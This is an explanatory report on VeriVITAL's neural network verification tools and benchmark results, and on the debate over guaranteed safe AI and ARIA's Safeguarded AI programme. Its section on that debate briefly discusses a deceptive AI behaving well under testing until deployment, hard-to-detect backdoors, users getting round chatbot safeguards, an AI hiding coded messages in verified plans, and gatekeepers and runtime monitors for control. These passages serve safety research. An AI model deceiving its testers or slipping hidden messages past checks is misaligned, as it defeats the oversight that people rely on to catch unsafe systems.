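# VeriVITAL's neural network verification and the safety of advanced AI

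## What VeriVITAL proves about neural networks, and how

Neural network verification tries to prove how a trained neural network behaves. A verifier takes a network and a specification, which precisely defines a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the outputs. It then either proves that the condition holds for every allowed input or finds an input for which it fails. Testing can find faults but cannot rule them out, because each test checks only one input.

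VeriVITAL (the Verification and Validation for Intelligent and Trustworthy Autonomy Laboratory) builds such verifiers at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, Tennessee. Its director, Taylor T. Johnson, is a computer scientist and licensed engineer. Before turning to neural networks, he worked on cyber-physical systems, which are machines with computers inside them, such as cars, aircraft and medical devices. *Let's Talk AI with Taylor T. Johnson* (Johnson and Steffen, 2025) describes his mission as developing verification methods that help assure "the safe, secure, and trustworthy development and use of AI", especially in safety-critical systems.

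Johnson lists applications in aerospace, cars, power grids, robotics, medical imaging and malware detection in his curriculum vitae. *Generative Neural Network Verification in Medical Imaging Analysis* (Johnson, Oguz and colleagues, 2024) describes one project, which verifies networks that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in three-dimensional MRI scans. Johnson puts his sponsored research at about $34.5 million. The sponsors include US Air Force and Navy research offices, the defence research agency DARPA, the National Security Agency, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy, along with Toyota, NVIDIA and MathWorks, which makes the programming environment MATLAB.

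Johnson also co-founded the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which has compared verifiers on shared problems every year since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, including Johnson, report on the latest round in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). The lab entered two of its own tools in that round.

Neither Johnson nor the lab appears to have published a view on the alignment of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) or on guaranteed safe AI, a family of proposals for quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems. In the interview with Steffen, Johnson doubted that he would live to see artificial general intelligence, dismissed "killer robots", and worried more about AI concentrating power in a few companies, governments or individuals. The interview predates the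 models of 2026, and he may have changed his mind since. He has also been willing to question his own field, and in *Is Neural Network Verification Useful and What Is Next?* (Johnson, 2025) he promised a critical look at where such proofs are and are not useful.

### The verification question

A neural network is a function $f$ that turns one list of numbers into another. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the question that every verifier faces as

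$$\forall x \in X:\quad \psi(f(x)).$$

Here $X$ is the set of allowed inputs and $\psi$ is the condition on the output. An input in $X$ whose output violates $\psi$ is a counterexample. Verifiers usually search for a counterexample, and showing that none can exist proves that every input in $X$ produces an output that satisfies $\psi$.

Researchers have studied one specification more than any other. Take an image $x_0$ that a classifier correctly assigns to class $c$, and let every pixel change by at most $\varepsilon$. Local robustness is the property that no such change alters the classification. With $f_j(x)$ for the score of class $j$, it reads

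$$\|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f_c(x) > f_j(x) \quad \text{for every } j \ne c.$$

Even a tiny $\varepsilon$ allows too many variants of an image to test one by one. A small greyscale image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and if each can stay the same or move one grey level up or down, there are as many as $3^{784}$ variants, roughly $10^{374}$. A successful proof covers all of them, but it applies only to variants of that one image, so every other image needs its own proof.

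Specifications can also concern physical quantities. The field's standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network has five inputs. A specification restricts these inputs to a range of encounters and limits the advice the network may output for them.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it can settle every question it accepts, given enough time. Verifiers that are sound but not complete need much less computation, and they usually rely on over-approximation. The reachable set, meaning all the outputs that the inputs in $X$ can produce, often has a very complicated shape, so the verifier computes a simpler set that contains it. If the simpler set contains no forbidden outputs, neither does the reachable set. If it does contain some, the network may or may not be able to produce them,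 so the verifier must return "unknown".

### Star sets and linear layers

Everything then depends on how the verifier describes sets of points. VeriVITAL uses star sets. A star set has a centre $c$, some direction vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$ and a list of linear constraints:

$$\{\, c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m \;:\; P\alpha \le q \,\}.$$

The set contains every point reached by starting at the centre and moving along the directions by amounts $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_m$ that satisfy $P\alpha \le q$. This form can describe any bounded shape with flat faces and no dents, in any number of dimensions.

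A linear layer computes $Wx + b$ for a weight matrix $W$ and an offset $b$. Applied to a star, it moves the centre $c$ to $Wc + b$, changes each direction $v_i$ to $Wv_i$, and leaves the constraints on the $\alpha$s unchanged. The result is another star, and computing it requires some matrix multiplication but no approximation.

Keeping the $\alpha$s can give tighter bounds, as a small example shows. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie anywhere in $[-1,1]$, and let a layer compute $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$. In the sum $y_1 + y_2$, the $x_2$ cancels, leaving $2x_1$, so the sum lies in $[-2,2]$. A verifier that stores only an interval for each value loses this cancellation. It has $[-2,2]$ for both $y_1$ and $y_2$, and adds the endpoints to get $[-4,4]$. A sum of 4 would require both values to equal 2, but $y_1 = 2$ only when $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, which makes $y_2 = 0$. Vorobyov and Ilyushin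 use these same numbers to show how intervals lose precision.

As a star, the input square has centre $(0,0)$, directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and coefficients $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ between $-1$ and $1$. The layer turns the directions into $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, so $y_1 = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2$ and $y_2 = \alpha_1 - \alpha_2$. Their sum is $2\alpha_1$, which again has the range $[-2,2]$. This proves the specification $y_1 + y_2 \le 3$, for which intervals give only "unknown".

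The same loss shows up on real problems. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, compared the lab's main tool, NNV, with MathWorks' verification library on 40 ACAS Xu problems. The library's interval bounds proved none of them. NNV's star-based over-approximation proved 19, taking under a second each on average. (The library does have a more precise method, but it does not accept this type of specification.)

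### What happens at a ReLU

Verification would be easy if networks had only linear layers, but they also have activation functions between those layers. A very common one is the ReLU, which outputs $\max(0, x)$, so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

For each neuron, the verifier first solves two small linear optimisation problems to find the range $[l, u]$ that the ReLU's input can take over the current star. If $l \ge 0$, the ReLU leaves the input unchanged. If $u \le 0$, the output is always zero. In both cases the set remains a single, exact star. "Crossing" neurons, with $l < 0 < u$, are harder because the ReLU sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the result may no longer be a single convex shape. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, the 2019 paper by Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues that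 set out the lab's method, gives two ways to handle these neurons.

The exact method splits the star in two. One piece has the added constraint $x \ge 0$ and passes through unchanged. The other has the added constraint $x < 0$, and the verifier sets that coordinate to zero. Both resulting pieces are stars, and together they contain exactly the outputs the neuron can produce.

The approximate way keeps one star. It introduces a new variable $\beta$ for the neuron's output and ties it to the input by three inequalities:

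$$\beta \ge 0, \qquad \beta \ge x, \qquad \beta \le \frac{u\,(x - l)}{u - l}.$$

On a graph of output against input, these lines enclose a triangle. The bent line of the ReLU forms two of its sides, and the rest of the triangle consists of input-output pairs that the ReLU cannot produce.

For a single value $x$ in $[-1,1]$, the exact method gives one piece with outputs from 0 to 1 and another whose output is always 0, so the output lies in $[0,1]$. The triangle requires $\beta \ge 0$, $\beta \ge x$ and $\beta \le (x+1)/2$, which gives the same range. But at $x = 0$ the true output is 0, while the triangle allows any value from 0 to $1/2$, and this slack can loosen the bounds on later layers.

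A tiny network that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - x$ outputs 0 for every $x$. (A third neuron whose input never drops below zero can carry $x$ forward.) At $x = 0$, the triangles allow the first term to be $1/2$ while the second is 0, or the reverse, so the computed output range is $[-1/2, 1/2]$. The exact method therefore proves the true specification "the output is at most 0.4", while the triangles leave it unknown.

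That precision can require a lot of computation. A crossing neuron may cut every star that reaches it, so each one can double the number of stars, and $n$ of them can produce $2^n$. Fifty crossing neurons could in principle produce more than $10^{15}$ stars. In practice the count is usually far lower, as Tran and colleagues point out. The tiny network, for example, has two crossing neurons but yields two stars instead of four, because once $x \ge 0$, the second neuron's input $-x$ cannot be positive, so there is nothing left to cut. VeriVITAL's *Star Set Reachability* adds ways to shorten the computation, such as discarding empty pieces early and spreading the rest over several processor cores.

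These help, but the exponential worst case isn't specific to star sets. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the 2017 paper on Reluplex, an earlier verifier, showed that robustness verification for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The triangles avoid the exponential growth because each crossing neuron adds only one variable and three constraints to a single star.

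Once the stars have passed through the last layer, the verifier checks whether any of them overlaps the region of forbidden outputs, which is another quick linear problem. An overlap found by the approximate method may not be a real violation, but one found by the exact method always is. The exact method can also identify every input that causes the violation, because the $\alpha$s in the output star are the same ones that described the input. Suppose the specification in the two-input example had been $y_1 + y_2 \le 1$. The outputs violate it where $2\alpha_1 > 1$, so the counterexamples are exactly the inputs with $x_1 > 1/2$. Most testing methods would produce only one of these inputs.

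### NNV, NNV3 and n2v

The lab has built all these methods in NNV, an open-source MATLAB toolbox. Its user guide, VeriVITAL's *Verification Methods*, describes both treatments of the ReLU, with the approximate one as the default. NNV also has a setting that skips some of the range-finding optimisation to give faster but looser answers.

For hard problems, the lab runs the methods in order of how much computation they need, starting with the least. In the description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, NNV first tests the network on a fixed number of sampled inputs to look for a counterexample. This is a sensible first step because running the network takes little computation and a single counterexample disproves the property. If NNV finds none, it tries a coarse relaxation. If the result is "unknown", it tries a tighter relaxation and then exact analysis where possible, until it has an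 answer or runs out of time. The lab chooses which method to start with based on the size of the network and its input. It also has a sampling-based method for larger networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

NNV3, the 2026 version, mostly widens the range of things one can ask about. Tumlin and colleagues describe its additions as variations on the same template of centre, directions and constraints:

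- ModelStar lets the network's weights vary instead of, or along with, its inputs, for instance because someone has rounded them to save memory. On 100 images of handwritten digits, with the weights of one layer varying by about as much as 8-bit rounding would cause, it proved the classification safe for 69. An earlier method managed 13.
- VolumeStar handles video and three-dimensional scans. It proved robustness for seven of ten four-frame clips of digits and left the other three unknown.
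- GraphStar covers networks that work on graphs, such as models of an electricity grid.
- FairNNV checks fairness, for example whether changing only a person's sensitive attribute could change a prediction. For a small classifier trained on census data it certified 89% of inputs. When the other features could vary as well, by up to 0.10, the figure fell to 22%.

Tumlin and colleagues present these small experiments as demonstrations of feasibility. They say NNV's strength is its breadth, and concede that specialised tools may beat it on particular benchmarks.

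NNV3 does not yet handle attention, the central mechanism in today's large language models, or autoregressive networks, which generate output piece by piece and feed each piece back in. This gap matters a good deal for advanced AI. The toolbox's home page, VeriVITAL's *NNV*, lists vision transformers, which normally rely on attention, among the supported architectures. That is hard to reconcile with the paper, where Tumlin and colleagues describe transformers as future work and say only that this work has started.

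The lab's other entry in the 2026 competition was n2v, a Python successor to NNV. It works directly with PyTorch, which many researchers use to build their networks, and it needs no MATLAB licence. It keeps NNV's star sets and its exact and approximate analyses. It can also search for counterexamples by following the network's gradients towards a violation, whereas NNV's user guide describes random sampling.

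## The dispute over formal guarantees for advanced AI

VeriVITAL proves specifications about a network's numerical inputs and outputs. With advanced AI, the bigger worry is what happens when someone runs the code, follows the plan or makes the molecule that an AI has designed. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want proofs to cover these consequences too. The 17 co-authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Several co-authors had already made separate proposals of this kind, and the paper gave these a common name and framework.

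### World model, specification and verifier

Guaranteed safe AI has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of the effects the AI's outputs would have. The safety specification defines which of those effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the AI, or something it has produced, meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose an AI proposes a switching plan for an electricity grid, and the specification requires that no power line overheat. A neural network verifier could prove that the numbers in the plan stay within some range. Whether the plan would overheat a line also depends on the line, the weather and the demand for power, so someone has to model these as well.

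Nobody can predict demand exactly, so the world model has to allow for uncertainty. It can assign probabilities where there are grounds for them and otherwise list a set of possibilities, in which case the verifier must prove the plan safe for every one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour as a set of possibilities, because an accurate model of a person would amount to an artificial general intelligence (AGI). This is over-approximation again, applied to the world instead of a network, with the same drawback that the verifier can't prove anything useful if the set includes too much.

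The framework grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | No world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything humans might want, in every context |
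| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | A sound bound on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a verifier strong enough only at level 8 or above. At level 8, the verifier's coverage of the space of possibilities is known. At level 9, the verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero. A successful NNV proof of local robustness would count as a level 9 result about a level 3 specification and would involve no world model.

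Any such bound holds only relative to the world model, and errors in the model can add up. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, then a plan that the verifier has proved safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

Over a thousand steps, a per-step error rate of one in a million gives a guarantee of 99.9%, while a rate of one in a thousand gives only 37%. The proof is equally valid in both cases, so justifying the guarantee mostly means justifying the value of $\varepsilon$.

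### What the proof has to be about

Dalrymple and colleagues allow the verifier to check only the AI's output, so their approach doesn't require a proof about the weights of a frontier model. In that case, it doesn't matter how the AI was built or whether anyone understands it. The AI must submit each plan to a gatekeeper with a proof that the plan meets the specification, and the gatekeeper allows the plan to be carried out only if the proof is valid.

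People can use a proof found by an untrustworthy AI because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. They need to trust only the checker, the specification and the world model. The checker can be small: Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point to a 300-line Python program that checks general mathematical proofs.

A clever AI might still hide something harmful, such as a coded message, in a plan that passes verification. To prevent this, Nora Ammann, one of the 17 co-authors, proposes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) to require a second proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI could then give that solution or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit of information. But most practical problems have many acceptable solutions, and for these she proposes a weaker limit on how much information the AI's choice can carry.

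### Why the proponents don't rely on testing

Developers now test frontier models largely by red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this finds real faults, but point out that finding none does little to prove a model is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safeguards within a day. Someone could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

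Testing becomes even less reliable as AI systems become more capable. A deceptive AI might recognise that it is being tested and behave well until deployment. Powerful AI would also change the world around it, so the old test conditions would no longer apply. Even a self-driving car that has covered a million miles safely may have trouble once other drivers learn that they can force it to give way.

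The paper compares AI safety to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI safety to similarly move from trial and error to calculation, with testing as one of several methods.

Dalrymple and colleagues make a good case that testing alone can't deliver high confidence, but this doesn't show that proofs would do better where testing falls short. To prove that ChatGPT wouldn't give harmful advice, someone would have had to define harmful advice formally, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves describe how hard that is.

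### The claim that proof is the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro go further and argue that provable safety is probably the only way to avoid existential risk from AGI. They want powerful hardware to run only "proof-carrying code", software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. To stop a terrorist from making a virus, for example, they would require safety proofs at every stage, from the AI that designs the virus to the DNA synthesiser and the drones that release it.

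Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect most of this code to consist of neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would do the learning, and other AI tools would turn what the networks learned into ordinary programs. They concede that an AI may need to reach the level of AGI before it can translate its own knowledge in this way, which some researchers would consider too late. As an alternative, they propose that a separate AI study the network's internals and extract the algorithms.

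Tegmark and Omohundro argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AGI. The theorem says that any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. Since computers have finitely many states, the two reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it.

For a fully described finite machine this is right, since checking every reachable state would itself be a proof. But that proof could be far too long for anyone to produce, so the lack of a *known* proof doesn't show that a system is unsafe. The theorem also covers only what is in the formal description, so a proof about a chip's logic doesn't rule out an attack that overheats the chip. For this reason, Tegmark and Omohundro also want verified hardware and tamper detection, but each addition requires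 a model of more of the physical world.

### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Andrew Dickson doubts it, and his critique is one of the two that Ammann considers most substantial. He starts by pointing out that proofs apply to systems of symbols with fixed rules. Engineers verified the onboard software of the Perseverance Mars lander, but this did not guarantee a safe landing, or even that the software would keep running, since a transistor could fail.

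A proof about the landing itself would need rules for the physical world, and Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set that a prover could use. The most feared AI threats also involve human bodies and minds, which are especially hard to model. Even a perfect model would need detailed data about the starting state, and Dickson notes that a Google project took years to map about a millionth of a human brain. He therefore expects no strong guarantees against the major AI threats in the near term, though he thinks formal verification will remain useful for finding software bugs.

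Ammann grants that every guarantee is about a model and that every model is imperfect, but she disputes that the model needs to be complete. A model can be sound without being precise. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is accurate if the temperature stays below 50, whatever its exact value. For the same reason, the model may not need a full description of the starting state.

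This seems to be a good answer to Dickson's demand for complete data, but it doesn't establish that sound models of the dangerous cases would be tight enough to use. One of Ammann's examples is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, whose designers approximated the contact between ball and rubber with three extra springs in a simulation. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat beginners. But she acknowledges that nobody has a certified bound on the simulation's error, so the example shows that a rough model can be useful but not whether a sound one was available.

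DNA synthesis is a harder test. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body. Ammann replies that one could instead check whether any protein in the virus could help it enter a human cell, by modelling how each viral protein interacts with each protein on the cell's surface. If none could, the virus could not infect people. Because this rule over-approximates, it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, and she says the full scheme is beyond current capabilities. The rule also covers only infection, so a DNA sequence that codes for a toxin would need a different specification.

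Steve Omohundro, commenting under Ammann's reply, defends a much simpler proposal in which a safety board would list the permitted sequences and the machine would provably make no others. He says that he and Tegmark never proposed an automatic test of which sequences are safe. But their 2023 paper describes an AI that would release only biochemical designs "provably safe for humans", so his proposal in practice narrows their earlier claim. The list avoids Dickson's objection by leaving people to judge which sequences are safe, so the proof covers only whether the machine keeps to the list.

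Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans to seize control, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker only needs a model good enough to find one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the gatekeeper might approve.

Ammann also tries to reduce how much anyone has to predict. In one design, an advanced AI controls a system while a simpler, trusted controller stands by as a backup. The verifier only has to prove, a couple of steps ahead, that the backup could still bring the system back to safety, not that the AI will always act safely. If the verifier can't prove this, the backup takes over. A runtime monitor can also trigger the switch when observations stop matching the world model. This suits a power grid or a vehicle, where there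 is usually a safe state to return to, but it would help little once an AI had published instructions for a weapon.

Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs, but still worries that it may not help enough with models and specifications until AI is already dangerous. Ammann expected AI assistants to draft the models and specifications for humans to audit. Her 2026 letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* reports clear progress on the proofs. People once needed about 27 person-years to verify seL4, an operating-system kernel of 9,300 lines. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, off-the-shelf AI models wrote verified code for 27% to 82% of the tasks, depending on the proof language. But the letter also concedes that getting specifications and assumptions right for real systems, which was Dickson's concern, "remains genuinely hard".

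### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds has a background in software testing. He maintained Hypothesis, a tool that searches for inputs on which a program breaks its stated properties. He likes formal verification, but in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) he argues that its advocates claim too much for it.

He argues that the weights of even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, are far beyond what formal tools can usefully verify. Ammann largely agrees, and so does Omohundro about transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Both consider the objection irrelevant because they would verify the AI's proposed actions instead of its weights.

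The more important objection, from Hatfield-Dodds, is that a guarantee relative to a world model hasn't solved the problem, only "moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather put the effort into threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and arguing directly about why it would or wouldn't.

Ammann answers that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least lets others inspect them. This is a real advantage, and threat modelling can also miss a danger that nobody thought of. But a formal proof mainly removes errors in the reasoning between assumptions and conclusion. That helps a great deal in a large program, where thousands of small steps can go wrong. If the doubtful part is an assumption about how people will respond to an AI, even a flawless proof helps much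 less, and Hatfield-Dodds's choice looks better.

He also objects to using AI only as a tool that produces verified software, because he expects explicit software to do worse than machine learning at the things machine learning does best. A tool is also easy to turn into an agent, because someone can ask it what to do next, carry out the answer and repeat. Omohundro replies that a powerful AI could solve any problem people want solved by accepting formal specifications and returning solutions with proofs. He agrees that others could turn such a tool into an agent, and wants secure infrastructure to prevent the damage. He also worries that capable models may soon run on phones, which would make them much harder to control than models that need enormous data centres.

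Ammann concedes that guaranteed safe AI has a limited scope. She sees it as a way to contain AI systems that are too dangerous to interact with directly but can't yet discover and exploit new physics, while still getting useful work out of them, such as managing electricity grids and supply chains. It doesn't try to give a highly advanced AI good goals. She doesn't think it is a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, and she considers it less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do.

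In a comment under her reply, Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when arguing that the work is feasible, but cite the dangers of current or near-future AI when arguing that it is important. He calls the agenda "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. Another commenter answers that this was unfair so soon after the 2024 paper, since the commenter knew of no researchers who had promised major projects that year.

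Hatfield-Dodds also says that runtime monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That is a fair criticism of the word "guaranteed", but less so of the design, which uses the monitor to check the world model. His point about scope is harder to answer. A gatekeeper that accepts only formally checkable outputs might make a dangerous AI much safer, but it would also rule out much of what people use AI for. Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would be left, and Ammann's post gives no estimate.

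### ARIA's change of direction

The best-funded attempt to settle such questions by building something is a programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched under Dalrymple in 2024. Its budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The original plan, which has since changed, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

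In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for this purpose. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. The programme had assumed that developers might keep high-risk AI off the open market, but ARIA now says this assumption has proved false.

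Ammann has taken over as director, with Dalrymple as an adviser. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become "less likely" and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. As of December 2026, ARIA is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and its team still hopes to extend its tools to physical systems.

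ARIA made these changes because a gatekeeper protects people only from the AI that goes through it, so its value falls if equally dangerous systems are available elsewhere. It didn't make them because proofs had failed. But the new focus makes the programme unlikely to settle the dispute soon. Verified software is the application that Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds already supported, and much of it needs no model of biology or human behaviour. Success there would be valuable, especially if it stopped attackers from stealing powerful models, but it wouldn't show that anyone can write an adequate world model for the harder cases.

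The two sides still disagree about whether proofs can apply to advanced AI systems, either by covering much larger networks or by checking what those networks produce. They also disagree about whether the properties people can prove are the ones that matter for safety.

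## How large a network can be verified

The largest network in VNN-COMP 2026 had 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The winning verifier proved every property in that benchmark, although some properties covered changes to only one pixel of an image. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters. But parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, and most tools did worse on a set of networks with fewer than 80,000 parameters.

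### What makes verification expensive

The exponential worst case arises because ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. Solving a 3-SAT puzzle means setting variables to true or false so that every clause, such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$", holds. Nobody knows a method that solves every such puzzle quickly. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark, SAT ReLU, that turns random 3-SAT puzzles into networks with one hidden layer.

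A small construction shows how this can work. Let each input range from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The clause above becomes the neuron

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_1 - x_2),$$

which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. To rule out values between 0 and 1, the network also computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ for each variable, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. An input that makes all these quantities zero solves the puzzle. A verifier that could always quickly find such an input, or prove that none exists, would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

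The benchmark has 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without. NNV and n2v both found a counterexample for every solvable puzzle but did not prove any of the others unsolvable, even though no network had more than about 35,000 parameters. Four other tools settled all 100. Although the problem is NP-complete, some tools can still do far better than others on a given set of problems.

Much of the difference between tools comes from how they handle crossing neurons, whose ReLU input can be either positive or negative. α,β-CROWN, the 2026 winner, first bounds the network's output. If the bounds are too loose, it splits a crossing neuron into its positive and negative cases and computes new bounds for each. It discards the cases that these bounds settle and splits the rest again. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, it doesn't need to solve a linear optimisation problem for each case, so a graphics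 processor (GPU) can handle thousands of cases at once. NNV's star-set methods do solve such problems and run on ordinary processors, which probably explains much of the gap between the two tools.

Approximate methods can avoid splitting, but their errors build up with depth. In the earlier example, a layer turns two inputs into their sum and difference. Applying it twice doubles both inputs, so if the inputs lie between −1 and 1, the values after ten such layers lie between −32 and 32. A verifier that stores only intervals doubles its range at every layer and gets −1,024 to 1,024. Star sets avoid this, but later layers can still magnify the overestimate from crossing neurons.

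Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed bounds for a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. The weights took about 4 gigabytes and the whole calculation nearly 27, more than any GPU in VNN-COMP had. Once a verifier starts splitting neurons, the weights may be only a small part of the memory it uses. α,β-CROWN has to tune and store the slope of its approximation for each neuron in each case. For one small digit classifier, the weights took 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes.

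### The 2026 competition

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 13 tools and 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and the limits within a benchmark usually add up to six hours or less. The organisers ran the tools on rented Amazon machines of equal cost, and each team could choose a machine with a GPU or one with more processor cores.

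A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and an "unknown" or a timeout scores zero. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the guess has more than a 93.75% chance of being correct. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and the highest possible total is 2,400.

α,β-CROWN won with 2344.0. Vibecheck, a new tool from Stony Brook University, came second with 2278.6. NNV came fifth with 1149.5 and n2v eighth with 984.5. NNV had also come fifth out of seven a year earlier, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and it earned about half of the available points both times. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in 2026, alone or with others, which may have helped it a little, but it also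 solved the most problems, or tied for the most, on nearly all of the others.

The table shows the share of problems solved in six benchmarks, ordered by the size of their largest network.

| Benchmark | Largest network (parameters) | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | NNV | n2v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 95.2% | 63.4% |
| SAT ReLU | 35,000 | 2–100 | 100% | 100% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
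| Vision transformers | 76,000 | 3,072 | 61.5% | 55.5% | 0% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.8 million | 3,072 | 80.0% | 79.0% | 52.5% | 16.0% |
| TLL Verify Bench | 67 million | 2 | 100% | 100% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 100% | 88.9% | 0% | 0% |

NNV did well on ACAS Xu's small networks for aircraft and much worse on CIFAR-100, whose networks sort small colour photographs into 100 classes. Its weakest nonzero result was on the "challenging certified training" benchmark, where it solved 5.0% of the problems and α,β-CROWN solved 63.3%. NNV solved three problems in that set, all by finding counterexamples, and produced no proofs.

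Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, built that set to be hard. He ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems for six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, and 5% remained unsolved. He then chose 60 problems for the competition, including 18 from the unsolved 5%. So the winner's 63.3% greatly understates how often it succeeds on these networks. The CIFAR-100 set also leaves out problems that a basic method could prove.

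### Why parameter count misleads

Training can make a network much easier to verify. Two of Kaulen's classifiers have the same design and sort the same kind of photographs, but he trained one to withstand pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the full brightness range and the other up to 8/255. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14.3% of the problems for the first network and only 1.3% for the second, even though the second network's problems allowed changes four times as large. However, the second network classified only 58% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 85% for the first.

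The number of inputs also matters, because a verifier can split the input ranges instead of the neurons. Cutting every range in half gives four boxes for a network with two inputs, but $2^{3072}$ for a small colour photograph. This helps explain why five tools solved every problem in TLL Verify Bench, whose networks have only two inputs but up to 67 million parameters, many of which are zero.

Even two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. For the ReluSplitter benchmark, Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen rewrote existing networks so that more neurons cross zero, without changing the networks' outputs. The benchmark includes both the original and the rewritten networks. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 problems, and NNV solved 47.5%.

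The 18 problems for VGGNet16, a well-known image classifier, range from changing a single pixel to changing every pixel. If only one pixel changes, the inputs to most neurons stay almost the same, so few of them should cross zero. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, which is impressive for a network of this size, but this doesn't show that it could prove robustness to large changes across the whole image.

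The vision transformers have roughly one two-thousandth as many parameters, but they use attention, as today's language models do. To make them easier to verify, the α,β-CROWN team used only two or three layers, few attention heads and a simpler form of normalisation. They classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The specification lets each pixel change by no more than 1/255, yet the competition's winner proved only 123 of 200 properties within the limit of 100 seconds each.

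One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems. The benchmark is weak evidence for such a remarkable advance, because its designers had removed the problems for which they could find counterexamples. A tool that always output "proved" would probably have got the same score. Another reason for caution is that ACT solved only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 problems.

### What larger models require giving up

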